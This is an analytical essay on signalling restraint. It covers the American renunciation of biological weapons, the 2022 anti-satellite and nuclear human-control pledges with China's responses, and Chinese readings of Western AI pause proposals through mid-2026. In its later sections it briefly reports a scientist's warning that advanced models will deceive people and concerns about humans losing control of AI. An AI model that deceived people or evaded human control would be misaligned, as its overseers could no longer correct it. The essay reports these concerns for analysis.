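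Biological weapons had little military value for a country with a large nuclear arsenal, but secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". On this account, Nixon wanted to persuade those countries that the weapons were not worth the effort, a misleading claim. He also faced heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker 2002) examines how the administration made the decision and some of its unintended consequences.

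The Soviet Union knew about the American trials, including large ones over the Pacific in the 1960s, so it had reason to doubt that the weapons were useless. The renunciation was also a weak signal by Yoder's standard, because even a hostile United States might have given up a weapon it hardly needed.

The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. It converted much of Fort Detrick, its main biological weapons laboratory, to cancer research, and also converted its production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas. It invited minister-level Soviet officials to visit the converted sites, but they were dismissive, according to slides on the Soviet programme from CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland.

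In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in violation of Nixon's order. This was far too little for a weapons programme, but the discovery showed that even the president could not be sure his own officials had obeyed him.

### A treaty without inspections

Britain, which had already given up its own biological weapons, proposed a treaty against them in July 1969. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the two governments removed a ban on research and the provisions for on-site verification. The United States had already decided to give up the weapons regardless of what other countries did, which probably made it less insistent on inspections.

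Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union declared that it had no such weapons when it ratified the convention.

The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928. At the end of 1971, about four months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision less precisely, to between 1969 and 1971. The relevant Soviet papers are still secret.

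The Soviet ministries of defence, agriculture and health each ran part of the new programme. Another part belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work but answered to a directorate of the armed forces. Together they had 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven or eight plants that could begin mass production if a major war seemed near. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* puts the number of scientists, engineers and support staff at 65,000.

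Biopreparat hid its purpose even from most of its employees. Each institute had one cover story about civilian research and a second about defence against biological attack, for people who needed to know more. At one institute with a staff of 4,200, only 30 had clearance to know that the work was for weapons. Many of the others may have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought only a child could have failed to understand its purpose.

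### What Soviet officials believed

The expansion alone does not show how Moscow read Nixon's announcement. If Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating, they would have wanted to keep up, but if they thought the Americans had stopped, they could have seen a chance to get ahead.

Some evidence suggests that Soviet officials suspected deception. Scientists at the Defence Ministry's institutes knew about the treaty, but their superiors told them that the United States was violating it and that their job was to defend the motherland. At Biopreparat, officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, gave occasional briefings on the American threat but never presented evidence. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy director, later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991.

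The same claim reached Gorbachev in May 1990, when Lev Zaikov, the party secretary in charge of the defence industry, described the Soviet programme to him in a memorandum and added that the United States had one too. Gorbachev then told Western leaders that he had heard this. But the memorandum also contained false information about the Soviet programme, so Zaikov may have been making an excuse rather than reporting what he believed.

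American intelligence may have encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to send messages claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. In the magazine article *Polyakov's Run*, the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff (2000) drew attention to the affair and asked whether the Americans had been "a little too clever".

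The people running the operation had not told the rest of the government. In 1971 the FBI briefed some State Department officials, one of whom alerted the National Security Council, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Historians do not know whether the Americans sent a final message to end the affair or just stopped writing and left the lie uncorrected.

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists for their 2012 history of the programme, and called the operation "a horrendous mistake". It may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a passage in which they wrote that false information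 may have led the Soviets to greatly expand their work on anthrax.

Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former party staff, diplomats and managers of the weapons programme. The Central Committee papers he had seen never mentioned the messages, though those papers dated from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. These views are compatible if the messages affected how much the Soviet Union spent on one weapon but not whether it broke the treaty. The timing doesn't settle the matter, because the messages stopped only months before the Central Committee approved the expansion.

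The other explanation is that Soviet leaders believed Nixon and saw an opportunity. Arkady Shevchenko, an adviser to Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, recalled that the armed forces did not object to signing the treaty because, without international controls, nobody would know whether they complied. Shevchenko was well placed to hear such talk, but he published his account for Western readers after defecting. CISSM treats the account as evidence of purely cynical deception.

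Soviet scientists had their own reasons to want the programme. For decades the party had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said the party would not pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the programme's most influential advocate.

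Ovchinnikov and his allies told the leadership that the Soviet Union had to match American efforts to use the new biology for weapons. Whether or not they believed this, the claim helped them get funding. Soviet leaders were also used to seeing the United States as a competitor in this field. Zilinskas cites Garthoff's report that a secret decree in August 1967, when the United States still had a biological weapons programme, called for Soviet preparations to match it.

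Zilinskas thinks the Soviet General Staff valued biological weapons partly because its enemies would not know about them and so could not defend against them. This reasoning suits a government that expects to be the only one with such weapons. But the General Staff could have reasoned the same way while fearing a secret American programme, because weapons of Soviet design could still have surprised the Americans.

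Different people in the Soviet system probably believed different things. Many scientists believed that the Americans were cheating, because the officials they relied on for information said so. The people who made the decision probably cared less whether the claim was true. They wanted the weapons, expected to keep them secret and could use the supposed American programme to justify the work.

### Why time did not help

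Even a fair-minded Soviet analyst would have struggled to confirm that the Americans had stopped. Suppose that in late 1969 he thinks it equally likely that they have stopped and that they have moved the work elsewhere. An honest government would convert Fort Detrick, but a dishonest one would probably do so too, as cover. If he puts the chance that a dishonest government would convert it at 0.9, seeing the conversion lowers his estimate of the probability of a secret programme only from 0.50 to 0.47.

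Soviet leaders could also wait for their spies to find evidence of a hidden American programme. In an invented example where the spies have a 5% chance each year of discovering such a programme, two years without a discovery lower the probability that one exists to 0.45, and 20 years lower it to 0.24. Soviet intelligence never located a secret American programme between 1971 and 1992, but Soviet leaders had made their decision within about two years of Nixon's announcement.

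American analysts, by contrast, suspected a weapons program that did exist. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* reported no reduction in Soviet offensive activity after the treaty took effect. Leitenberg and Zilinskas nevertheless judged much of the American intelligence from the 1970s to be thin and of doubtful value. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. When the Carter and Reagan administrations protested, Soviet diplomats replied that the complaints were harming the treaty and destroying détente.

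Proof came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990, according to the National Security Archive. Alibek took a draft reply to Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew "none of what is written here is true". Over the next 14 months, American and British officials raised the matter with Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to 15 times. Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it.

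The prospect of inspections influenced the Soviet Union more than the American example did. In November 1986 the Politburo began planning to destroy its biological stockpiles, because negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty had made visits by foreign inspectors likely. It still intended to continue the research, and the armed forces delayed the destruction until about 1989.

Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that there had been an offensive programme, and inspectors' visits over the next two years confirmed American and British suspicions. But the Russian armed forces then demanded access to American medical laboratories abroad and long negotiations over definitions before they would open their own sites. The talks ended in 1996. Russia's three main military laboratories remained closed, and under Vladimir Putin the government again denied that the programme had existed. The United States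 did not always favour inspections either, and in 2001 it rejected a draft agreement to add verification to the 1972 treaty.

### Whether the United States gained by stopping

The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale, but this does not mean that the United States should have kept its biological weapons, because it could still deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Leitenberg found that Soviet delivery systems could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska. The danger was greater for China and America's European allies.

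Continuing the American programme might also have helped the Soviet one. Almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in earlier American work, and the Soviet armed forces apparently copied a weapon design from documents the Pentagon had carelessly made public. If the Americans had gone on to use the new genetics for weapons, they would probably have given Soviet scientists more to copy and a better argument for funding.

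The strongest argument against the American renunciation is that it made the Soviet programme more attractive, but Soviet leaders would quite likely have expanded the programme anyway. By Domaradskij's account, Soviet work in the late 1960s was so unproductive that the military command considered ending it. If Soviet leaders saw that the Americans had stopped, they could hope for a lead they had never had. But the 1967 decree predates Nixon's announcement, and Ovchinnikov wanted to catch up with Western biology whether or not the Pentagon was using it.

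Nixon could have demanded inspections in exchange for giving up the weapons. The demand would probably have failed, because the Soviet Union had withdrawn its own offer of two or three inspections during the test ban talks of 1963 and did not accept intrusive ones until the INF Treaty of 1987. Meanwhile, the United States would have had to keep a programme it considered nearly useless.

The effect on other countries is harder to judge. Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but later built biological weapons, and nobody can tell how many governments decided against them because of the American example. The treaty did give Washington and London a legal basis for their demands in 1990, which were easier to make because both had given up their own weapons.

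On balance, the United States was probably better off for renouncing biological weapons. Like Britain, the island in Jervis's example, it could survive being cheated, so it didn't need to know whether Moscow would follow. Its clearest mistake was continuing to send the false messages after 1969. They had no obvious benefit once there was no offensive programme to protect, and they gave Soviet officials a reason to disbelieve a promise the United States was keeping.

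## Two American pledges of 2022 and China's different answers

In 2022 the United States twice promised to hold back without waiting for its rivals, as Nixon had in 1969. In April it promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, and later that year it promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China called the satellite pledge a bid for advantage and voted against it at the United Nations. China did not adopt the nuclear pledge at first, but in November 2024 President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed a narrower version of it.

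### A human in the loop

Armed forces can use AI to look for missile launches in satellite data or to suggest how to respond. If the software mistakes a harmless event for an attack, a person has to be able to overrule it. In January 2021 an American government commission recommended that the main powers declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

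Britain promised in June 2022 to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons. In August the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, committing themselves to human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In October the Biden administration repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, and said it would keep a human "in the loop". Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a weapon with a human in the loop can engage only targets that a person has selected and authorised. Someone "on the loop" can stop the machine but does not have to approve its actions.

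China did not join the three Western powers. At the same conference, its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, attacked American nuclear policy as a product of Cold War thinking, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chinese Representative Severely Denounces the United States' Passive Policy Measures* (2022). China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, a promise the United States refuses to make. Chinese diplomats may therefore have seen little reason to applaud a smaller American pledge.

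### What Biden and Xi agreed

When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point about nuclear weapons. The U.S. Institute of Peace described it as China's first statement of this kind.

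The Lima wording covers less than the three Western powers promised in 2022. Their pledge applied to the actions that inform a decision and carry it out, but Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision. A government could let software detect an attack, identify the attacker and recommend a response, and still claim that a human made the decision. That claim would be true but offer little reassurance if the person had only five minutes to decide and no other source of information.

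Biden had only two months left in office, so the statement's effect depended heavily on what his successor did. Congress soon wrote a similar principle into the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year. In May 2026 Donald Trump's administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", both in informing the president's decisions and in executing them. In a white paper of November 2025, China wrote more generally that humans should bear ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control.

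Neither country, then, has renounced the principle, but they have done little to apply it. In July 2026, two months before Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a new dialogue on AI, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice. Those powers had not agreed on definitions or on what AI may do in a nuclear command system.

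### The promise not to destroy satellites

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile flies up from Earth and rams a satellite in orbit. The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed satellites of their own with such missiles. *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban* (Foye and Rosa Hernández, 2022) reports that a Russian test in November 2021 produced at least 1,500 pieces of trackable debris, and that astronauts on the International Space Station had to prepare for a collision.

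On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing", and called on other countries to promise the same. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) stated the aim of making this an international norm. The pledge still allowed the United States to develop and deploy such missiles, test them without hitting anything, and use them in a war. It also left out other ways of attacking satellites, such as jamming their signals or sending another satellite to damage them.

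The United States then took the idea to the United Nations. On 7 December 2022 the General Assembly adopted a resolution in favour of the test ban by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions, according to the voting record in its *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022). China and Russia voted against it and India abstained, so the United States was the only country with a proven missile of this kind that supported the resolution. Although 155 countries voted for the resolution, only 37 countries had made the pledge themselves by October 2023, according to Sooi's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023), which draws on official statements and interviews with diplomats and experts.

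### China's case against the test ban

Li Song told a UN meeting in May 2022 that China welcomed any measure that would really prevent an arms race in space, but opposed attempts to expand one country's military advantage in the name of arms control. He objected that the American pledge did not cover the development, deployment or use of weapons, according to the South China Morning Post's *China warns US against attempts to dominate outer space*.

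Liu reports in *China's military blasts US call to ban anti-satellite missile tests* that PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, claimed the United States had started anti-satellite missile tests in 1959, had carried out more than anyone else and no longer needed them. At the United Nations, a Chinese diplomat called the initiative a "cheat move".

China had made a similar complaint about the test ban treaty of 1963, but this time it had already demonstrated an anti-satellite weapon by destroying a satellite in a 2007 test. If a country with a proven missile loses little by giving up tests, China would have lost little too. A Chinese expert whom Sooi interviewed largely accepted this, and pointed out that such countries have no reason to test again just to demonstrate the technology.

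The expert had another reason for opposing the ban. A country under severe threat might destroy a satellite to show its determination, and the expert believed the Americans wanted to take this option away from their rivals. China's objection meant only that it preferred to keep the option of another test, not that it planned one. Giving up that option would have been a real but fairly small loss, because China could still have threatened satellites in other ways.

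One can argue that the pledge favoured the United States regardless of who had tested more. Audrey Schaffer, a space official on Biden's National Security Council, said that the United States probably depends on space more than any other country. It therefore had the most to gain if others became less willing to destroy satellites, and the Pentagon supported the pledge early on. An official from an American ally told Sooi that Washington wanted to keep some flexibility in space and that the wording of the resolution took account of this.

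Missile defence was one area where the United States kept this flexibility. An interceptor built to hit a warhead can also hit a satellite, and in 2008 the United States used one to destroy a failing spy satellite. Washington said it did this to protect people on the ground, and the Chinese expert complained that it had never admitted this was an anti-satellite test. A Russian expert wondered whether anyone would agree on how to tell missile defence tests from anti-satellite tests.

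China was therefore right that the pledge suited American interests and did not restrict important American capabilities. That made it a weak signal by Yoder's standard, but the concern about debris may still have been sincere. Debris threatens every country's satellites, and China had a crewed space station by 2022. China joined Russia and five other governments in calling the pledge "a step in the right direction", though they considered it insufficient.

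China's preferred alternative could also be called biased. Since 2008 China and Russia had promoted a draft treaty to ban placing weapons in space and using force against satellites. Washington suspected that they were coordinating to limit American space technology, while France objected that the draft did not cover threats launched from the ground. The American initiative would have stopped destructive tests of missiles that China already had, while the draft treaty would have restricted space weapons that Beijing and Moscow feared the United States might build.

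Another of the opponents' main arguments was that the resolution was unfair to countries without such weapons, but most of those countries voted for it. A South African official told Sooi that advanced countries seemed to be telling others not to reach milestones they themselves had already passed, though South Africa still voted in favour. A diplomat from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, said that some members saw the resolution as a ploy to embarrass China, Russia and India over their past tests.

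The way the United States presented its pledge made this suspicion worse. The White House had cited China's 2007 test as an example of the danger, and American diplomats spoke of responsible and irresponsible behaviour, so a Chinese vote in favour could have looked like an admission of guilt. The Chinese expert also thought that, given the state of relations, China would find it very hard to support any American initiative, "and vice-versa".

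### The Political Declaration and the military AI summits

The same pattern appeared when governments began to discuss military AI more broadly. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague. China and the United States both endorsed its call to action, a short list of general principles. At the summit the United States also presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

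The declaration asks governments to test military AI thoroughly, train the people who use it, and make sure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It is not legally binding and does not ban any weapons. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China has not. Tan Jian, who spoke for China in The Hague, urged countries to oppose the pursuit of absolute military advantage through AI and to work through the United Nations.

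The first version of the declaration included the three Western powers' promise on nuclear weapons. The United States dropped this passage when it revised the text in November 2023. China did not join the revised version either, so the nuclear passage cannot have been its only objection.

A second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a longer text called the Blueprint for Action. It used the three Western powers' broad wording on nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but China did not. Xi affirmed the narrower wording in Lima two months later.

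The summits have since lost American support too. At the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, fewer than half of the countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. A rival that had suspected the United States of using such texts to limit others could now point out that Washington would not sign one itself.

### Why China accepted the Lima statement

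China had also joined a statement on nuclear war in January 2022. The five recognised nuclear powers affirmed together that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) recalls. This makes seven texts to compare:

| Text | Who put it forward | Main content | China's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on nuclear war, January 2022 | The five nuclear powers together | Nobody should fight a nuclear war | Joined |
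| Paper on human control, August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Human control of all critical steps in nuclear use | Did not join |
| UN resolution, December 2022 | United States | No destructive anti-satellite missile tests | Voted against |
| Call to action, February 2023 | Dutch and South Korean hosts | General principles for military AI | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | United States | Safeguards for military AI | Did not join |
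| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | South Korea and its partners | Fuller principles, with the broad nuclear wording | Did not endorse |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | China and the United States together | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed |

China refused every text that the United States proposed alone or with its allies, but agreed to both of the texts that the two countries issued jointly. A joint statement spared Xi from appearing to follow an American lead and, unlike the satellite pledge, did not imply that China had behaved badly.

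But a text's source cannot explain all of China's decisions. China refused the Blueprint for Action, even though it came from much the same hosts as the call to action China had endorsed in 2023. The texts China accepted also asked for less than those it rejected. The joint statements were among the weakest, so seven cases are too few to separate the effect of who wrote a text from the effect of what it required.

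China has also backed an American text when it got something in return. By the time of the Lima meeting, the two countries had each co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI. These resolutions were easier to support because they dealt with civilian AI and did not require either country to give up a weapon. Still, China's co-sponsorship suggests that it does not reject everything Washington proposes.

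China probably answered the two pledges differently because of who benefits from the gaps in each. Narrowness does not explain the difference, since China criticised the satellite pledge for covering only one kind of test, then agreed to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which covers only one moment in a long chain of decisions. The satellite pledge left the United States with other means of attack and with more satellites to protect than China. The Lima statement does not fix the size of either country's arsenal, and it leaves both equally free to put AI into the systems that advise their leaders.

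The broader nuclear wording might have restricted China more than the United States. A country with a smaller and more vulnerable arsenal may be more inclined to automate its warning systems so that it can retaliate before an attack destroys its missiles. A strict rule about the actions that inform a decision could limit that automation, a problem the Lima wording avoids.

A sceptic would answer that China accepted the statement because it gave up nothing by doing so. Hardly any leader, whether hostile or peaceful, wants to let a computer start a nuclear war. Russia, India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control in some form, despite their very different relations with Washington. The promise is also hard to check because the software is hidden inside military command systems, whereas a destructive satellite test leaves debris that other countries can track.

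The sceptic is right that the statement reveals little about goodwill. Suppose Beijing initially puts the probability at 0.3 that the United States cares more about safety than advantage. It thinks a government that puts safety first would affirm human control with a probability of 0.98, and one that puts advantage first would do so with a probability of 0.95. The affirmation then raises the probability of goodwill only from 0.30 to 0.31. American officials would learn just as little about Chinese goodwill from Xi's agreement.

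A promise can be useful even if both sides would want to keep it anyway. Officials in both countries can cite the agreed sentence in the Lima statement if their own armed forces propose to automate too much, and the two governments could start from it if they ever negotiate over early warning or command systems. The statement is not known to have led either government to give up a system it wanted.

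## Chinese readings of Western AI safety proposals, 2023 to June 2026

In Lima, Biden and Xi agreed on a statement about one military use of AI. Between 2023 and June 2026, Western scientists and one leading company proposed going further by slowing or stopping the development of frontier models, the most capable general AI systems of their time. American companies built most of these models. Chinese officials insisted that every country had an equal right to develop AI, but several of China's best-known AI scientists shared the fears behind the proposals. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the leading laboratories should be able to pause together, and researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai responded with a long analysis of what the company stood to gain.

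### Chip controls and company power

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. American officials said they wanted to hinder China's armed forces, which they accused of using supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said in April 2023 that the controls were not meant to stifle China's economic modernisation. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) describes outside analysts who saw a broader aim. Gregory Allen thought the United States wanted to "choke off China's access to the future of AI". Another analyst thought the economic damage would far exceed the military concerns Washington had cited.

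When Western calls for a pause began in 2023, Chinese readers already knew that Washington was trying to slow at least part of China's AI development by other means.

Kot argues that a state fears a rival's civilian technology more when it can't tell how independent the rival's companies are of their government. He uses this to explain why American policy changed. The United States used to approve sales to civilian buyers in China and refuse sales that would directly help the military. As Xi Jinping tied companies and the military more closely together, the United States found it harder to tell these sales apart and restricted sales of the most advanced technology to the whole country.

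Chinese military researchers drew a similar conclusion about Western companies. Google DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, built AlphaGo, which beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A year later it beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's top player, as Lawfare reported. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), the political scientist Wenquan Xiao found in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* that Chinese military researchers consistently connected the laboratory's abilities with American state power and saw private firms' abilities as an extension of the state's.

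Patell and Guest point out that a rival may act on such a belief even if it is wrong. The belief was at least partly right by July 2025, when the Pentagon announced awards worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But a reader who sees American companies as part of the American state will tend to mistake a company's safety proposal for government policy, even when the government opposes it.

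Some Chinese writers on military AI also thought that the United States was trying to pull further ahead. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, quotes Wang Li of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company. Wang wrote that the United States had published a military strategy "to widen the gap with potential opponents", and that China urgently needed to catch up. Wang was describing weapons research, but someone who holds this view could easily see an American proposal that everyone slow down as another attempt to stay ahead.

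### The pause letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the signatories also included Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

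The letter would have been a poor way to preserve an American lead. It set a ceiling at the level of GPT-4, which no Chinese company had yet matched, so Chinese companies could have kept improving their models and caught up while OpenAI waited. A freeze that stopped all laboratories' work on the same day would have preserved the gap between them.

A scientist in Beijing could sign the letter without asking his country to accept a permanent disadvantage, because it proposed a ceiling rather than a freeze. A suspicious reader could still have found other reasons to dismiss it. Six months might have been too short for Chinese companies to close the gap, especially under the chip controls, and Musk founded his own AI company that year.

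The letter was also weak evidence that the leading companies were willing to hold back, though it was better evidence that many scientists were worried. Most of its signatories did not run a frontier laboratory, and Dario Amodei, who did, did not sign it.

### The claim to equal rights

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". He wanted people to keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments".

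China set out a fuller position that October in its Global AI Governance Initiative, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The initiative proposes that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

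These passages describe the American chip controls, for which Washington was seeking allied support, much better than the pause letter. They are therefore good evidence of how Beijing saw American technology policy, but weak evidence of how it read the proposal to pause. The same document calls for a system to test AI according to its level of risk and supports UN talks on an international institution to govern it.

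Two weeks later, Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, repeated there that countries of every size had "equal rights" to develop and use AI. China and the United States both signed the summit's declaration, which recognised that many AI risks cross borders and are best handled through international cooperation.

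The claim to equal rights does not settle what kind of pause China could accept. A freeze and a ceiling can both apply the same rule to every country, but only a ceiling lets countries that are behind catch up. China objected to the 1963 test ban because it seemed to work like a freeze, and the officials who used the language of equality in 2023 would probably have preferred a ceiling.

This position was in China's interest too. The initiative called for countries to make AI available under open-source terms, and a country that is behind gains when the leader shares its technology. American officials could therefore suspect that China wanted to overtake them, much as Lin and Ralston's respondents became more worried when China demanded equal treatment. Because each country proposed principles that suited it, neither government could learn much from them about the other's sincerity.

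In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos against "reckless competition among countries", which he said could lead to an obvious but ignored danger. That July, China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) acknowledged that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". At the United Nations in September, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu urged countries to oppose the use of AI "as a tool to maintain hegemony" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) and asked for equal participation in decisions about AI.

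Ding's warning and Ma's complaint are compatible. A government can believe both that AI may escape human control and that a rival will exploit this danger to stay ahead. In that case, more evidence of the danger will not remove its suspicion, because it already accepts the danger.

### Chinese scientists who share the fear

Zeng Yi went much further than the diplomats. He told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. The Global Times, which later attacked Amodei's essay as Cold War thinking, published his speech in July 2023. In a 2024 interview, he said that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might see humans as humans see ants. He also signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on the risks of AI.

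Others in China shared Zeng's concerns. In February 2025 China founded its own AI safety institute, whose leaders include Zeng, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, an expert on public policy. Yao warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and spoke of "existential risks". In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Xue complained that international agreements on AI were too fragmented.

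These statements were collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to jointly halt the development of superintelligence and so had a reason to look for encouraging quotations. Its list does not show how common such views are in China or how much they influence policy. It does show that fear of advanced AI is not confined to the West, since Yao and Zeng hold senior positions in an institute that speaks for China abroad.

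In October 2025, hundreds of public figures signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and control it. The journalist Jan Krikke, writing in Asia Times, called the signatories mostly Western and contrasted their alarm with Chinese confidence that the state can steer technology. He traced this confidence to Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought and to China's habit of long-term planning.

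Krikke's contrast fits the official emphasis on development, but it doesn't account well for Yao or Zeng, who are as worried as many of the Western signatories. A simpler explanation for much of the difference between them and Chinese officials is their different jobs. A scientist can warn about a danger without deciding who should give up what, while a diplomat has to consider whether the proposed remedy would leave China behind.

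The terms of the 2025 statement were less open to the charge of locking in the leading powers' advantage than those of the test ban that China rejected in 1963. The three countries that offered that treaty already had nuclear arsenals, but nobody had built a superintelligence in 2025. If the leader was closest to building one, a ban would have required it to give up more than its rivals. A rival could still worry that American companies would keep their lead in ordinary AI or continue in secret, and the signatories could not promise otherwise for the companies or the American government.

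Chinese policy experts often supported cooperation while criticising American restrictions. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued in April 2025 that China and the United States should rebuild trust to address the existential risks of AI. A year later, the US State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about Chinese companies' use of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Xiao responded that raising barriers to entry in the name of national security could stifle AI development worldwide, according to The East is Read's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*.

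### Anthropic's report of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on how much of its AI development the company had handed over to its own models. According to the report, Claude models had produced more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software in May.

They also described an experiment in which groups of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured how much of the gap the strong model closed between its weak supervisor's performance and its own performance when trained on correct answers. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap, and the agents closed 97%. Humans still chose the problem and decided how to score the results, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

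Favaro and Clark thought that full recursive self-improvement might never happen, but that it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for and might increase the risk of humans losing control. They did not claim that Claude could design its own successor.

They proposed that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". A meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. They wrote that if this became possible, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided the other leading developers did so too. A single laboratory could stop immediately, but they thought this would mostly change which company was in front.

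Some commentators overlooked these conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) described the proposal as a return of the 2023 letter with apparently more rational arguments. Not all reaction in Hong Kong was suspicious. Fong's column in The Standard, *AI race nears dangerous tipping point as Anthropic calls for global pause*, also described the proposal as a call for a worldwide freeze, but said the danger was no longer theoretical.

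### The Fudan researchers' case

On 17 June, five researchers at Fudan University published a reply, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). It begins by saying that Anthropic had called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause, which overstates what Favaro and Clark wrote. But it later sets out the conditions accurately, including the need for American and Chinese participation, and acknowledges that Anthropic had technical concerns as well as commercial ones.

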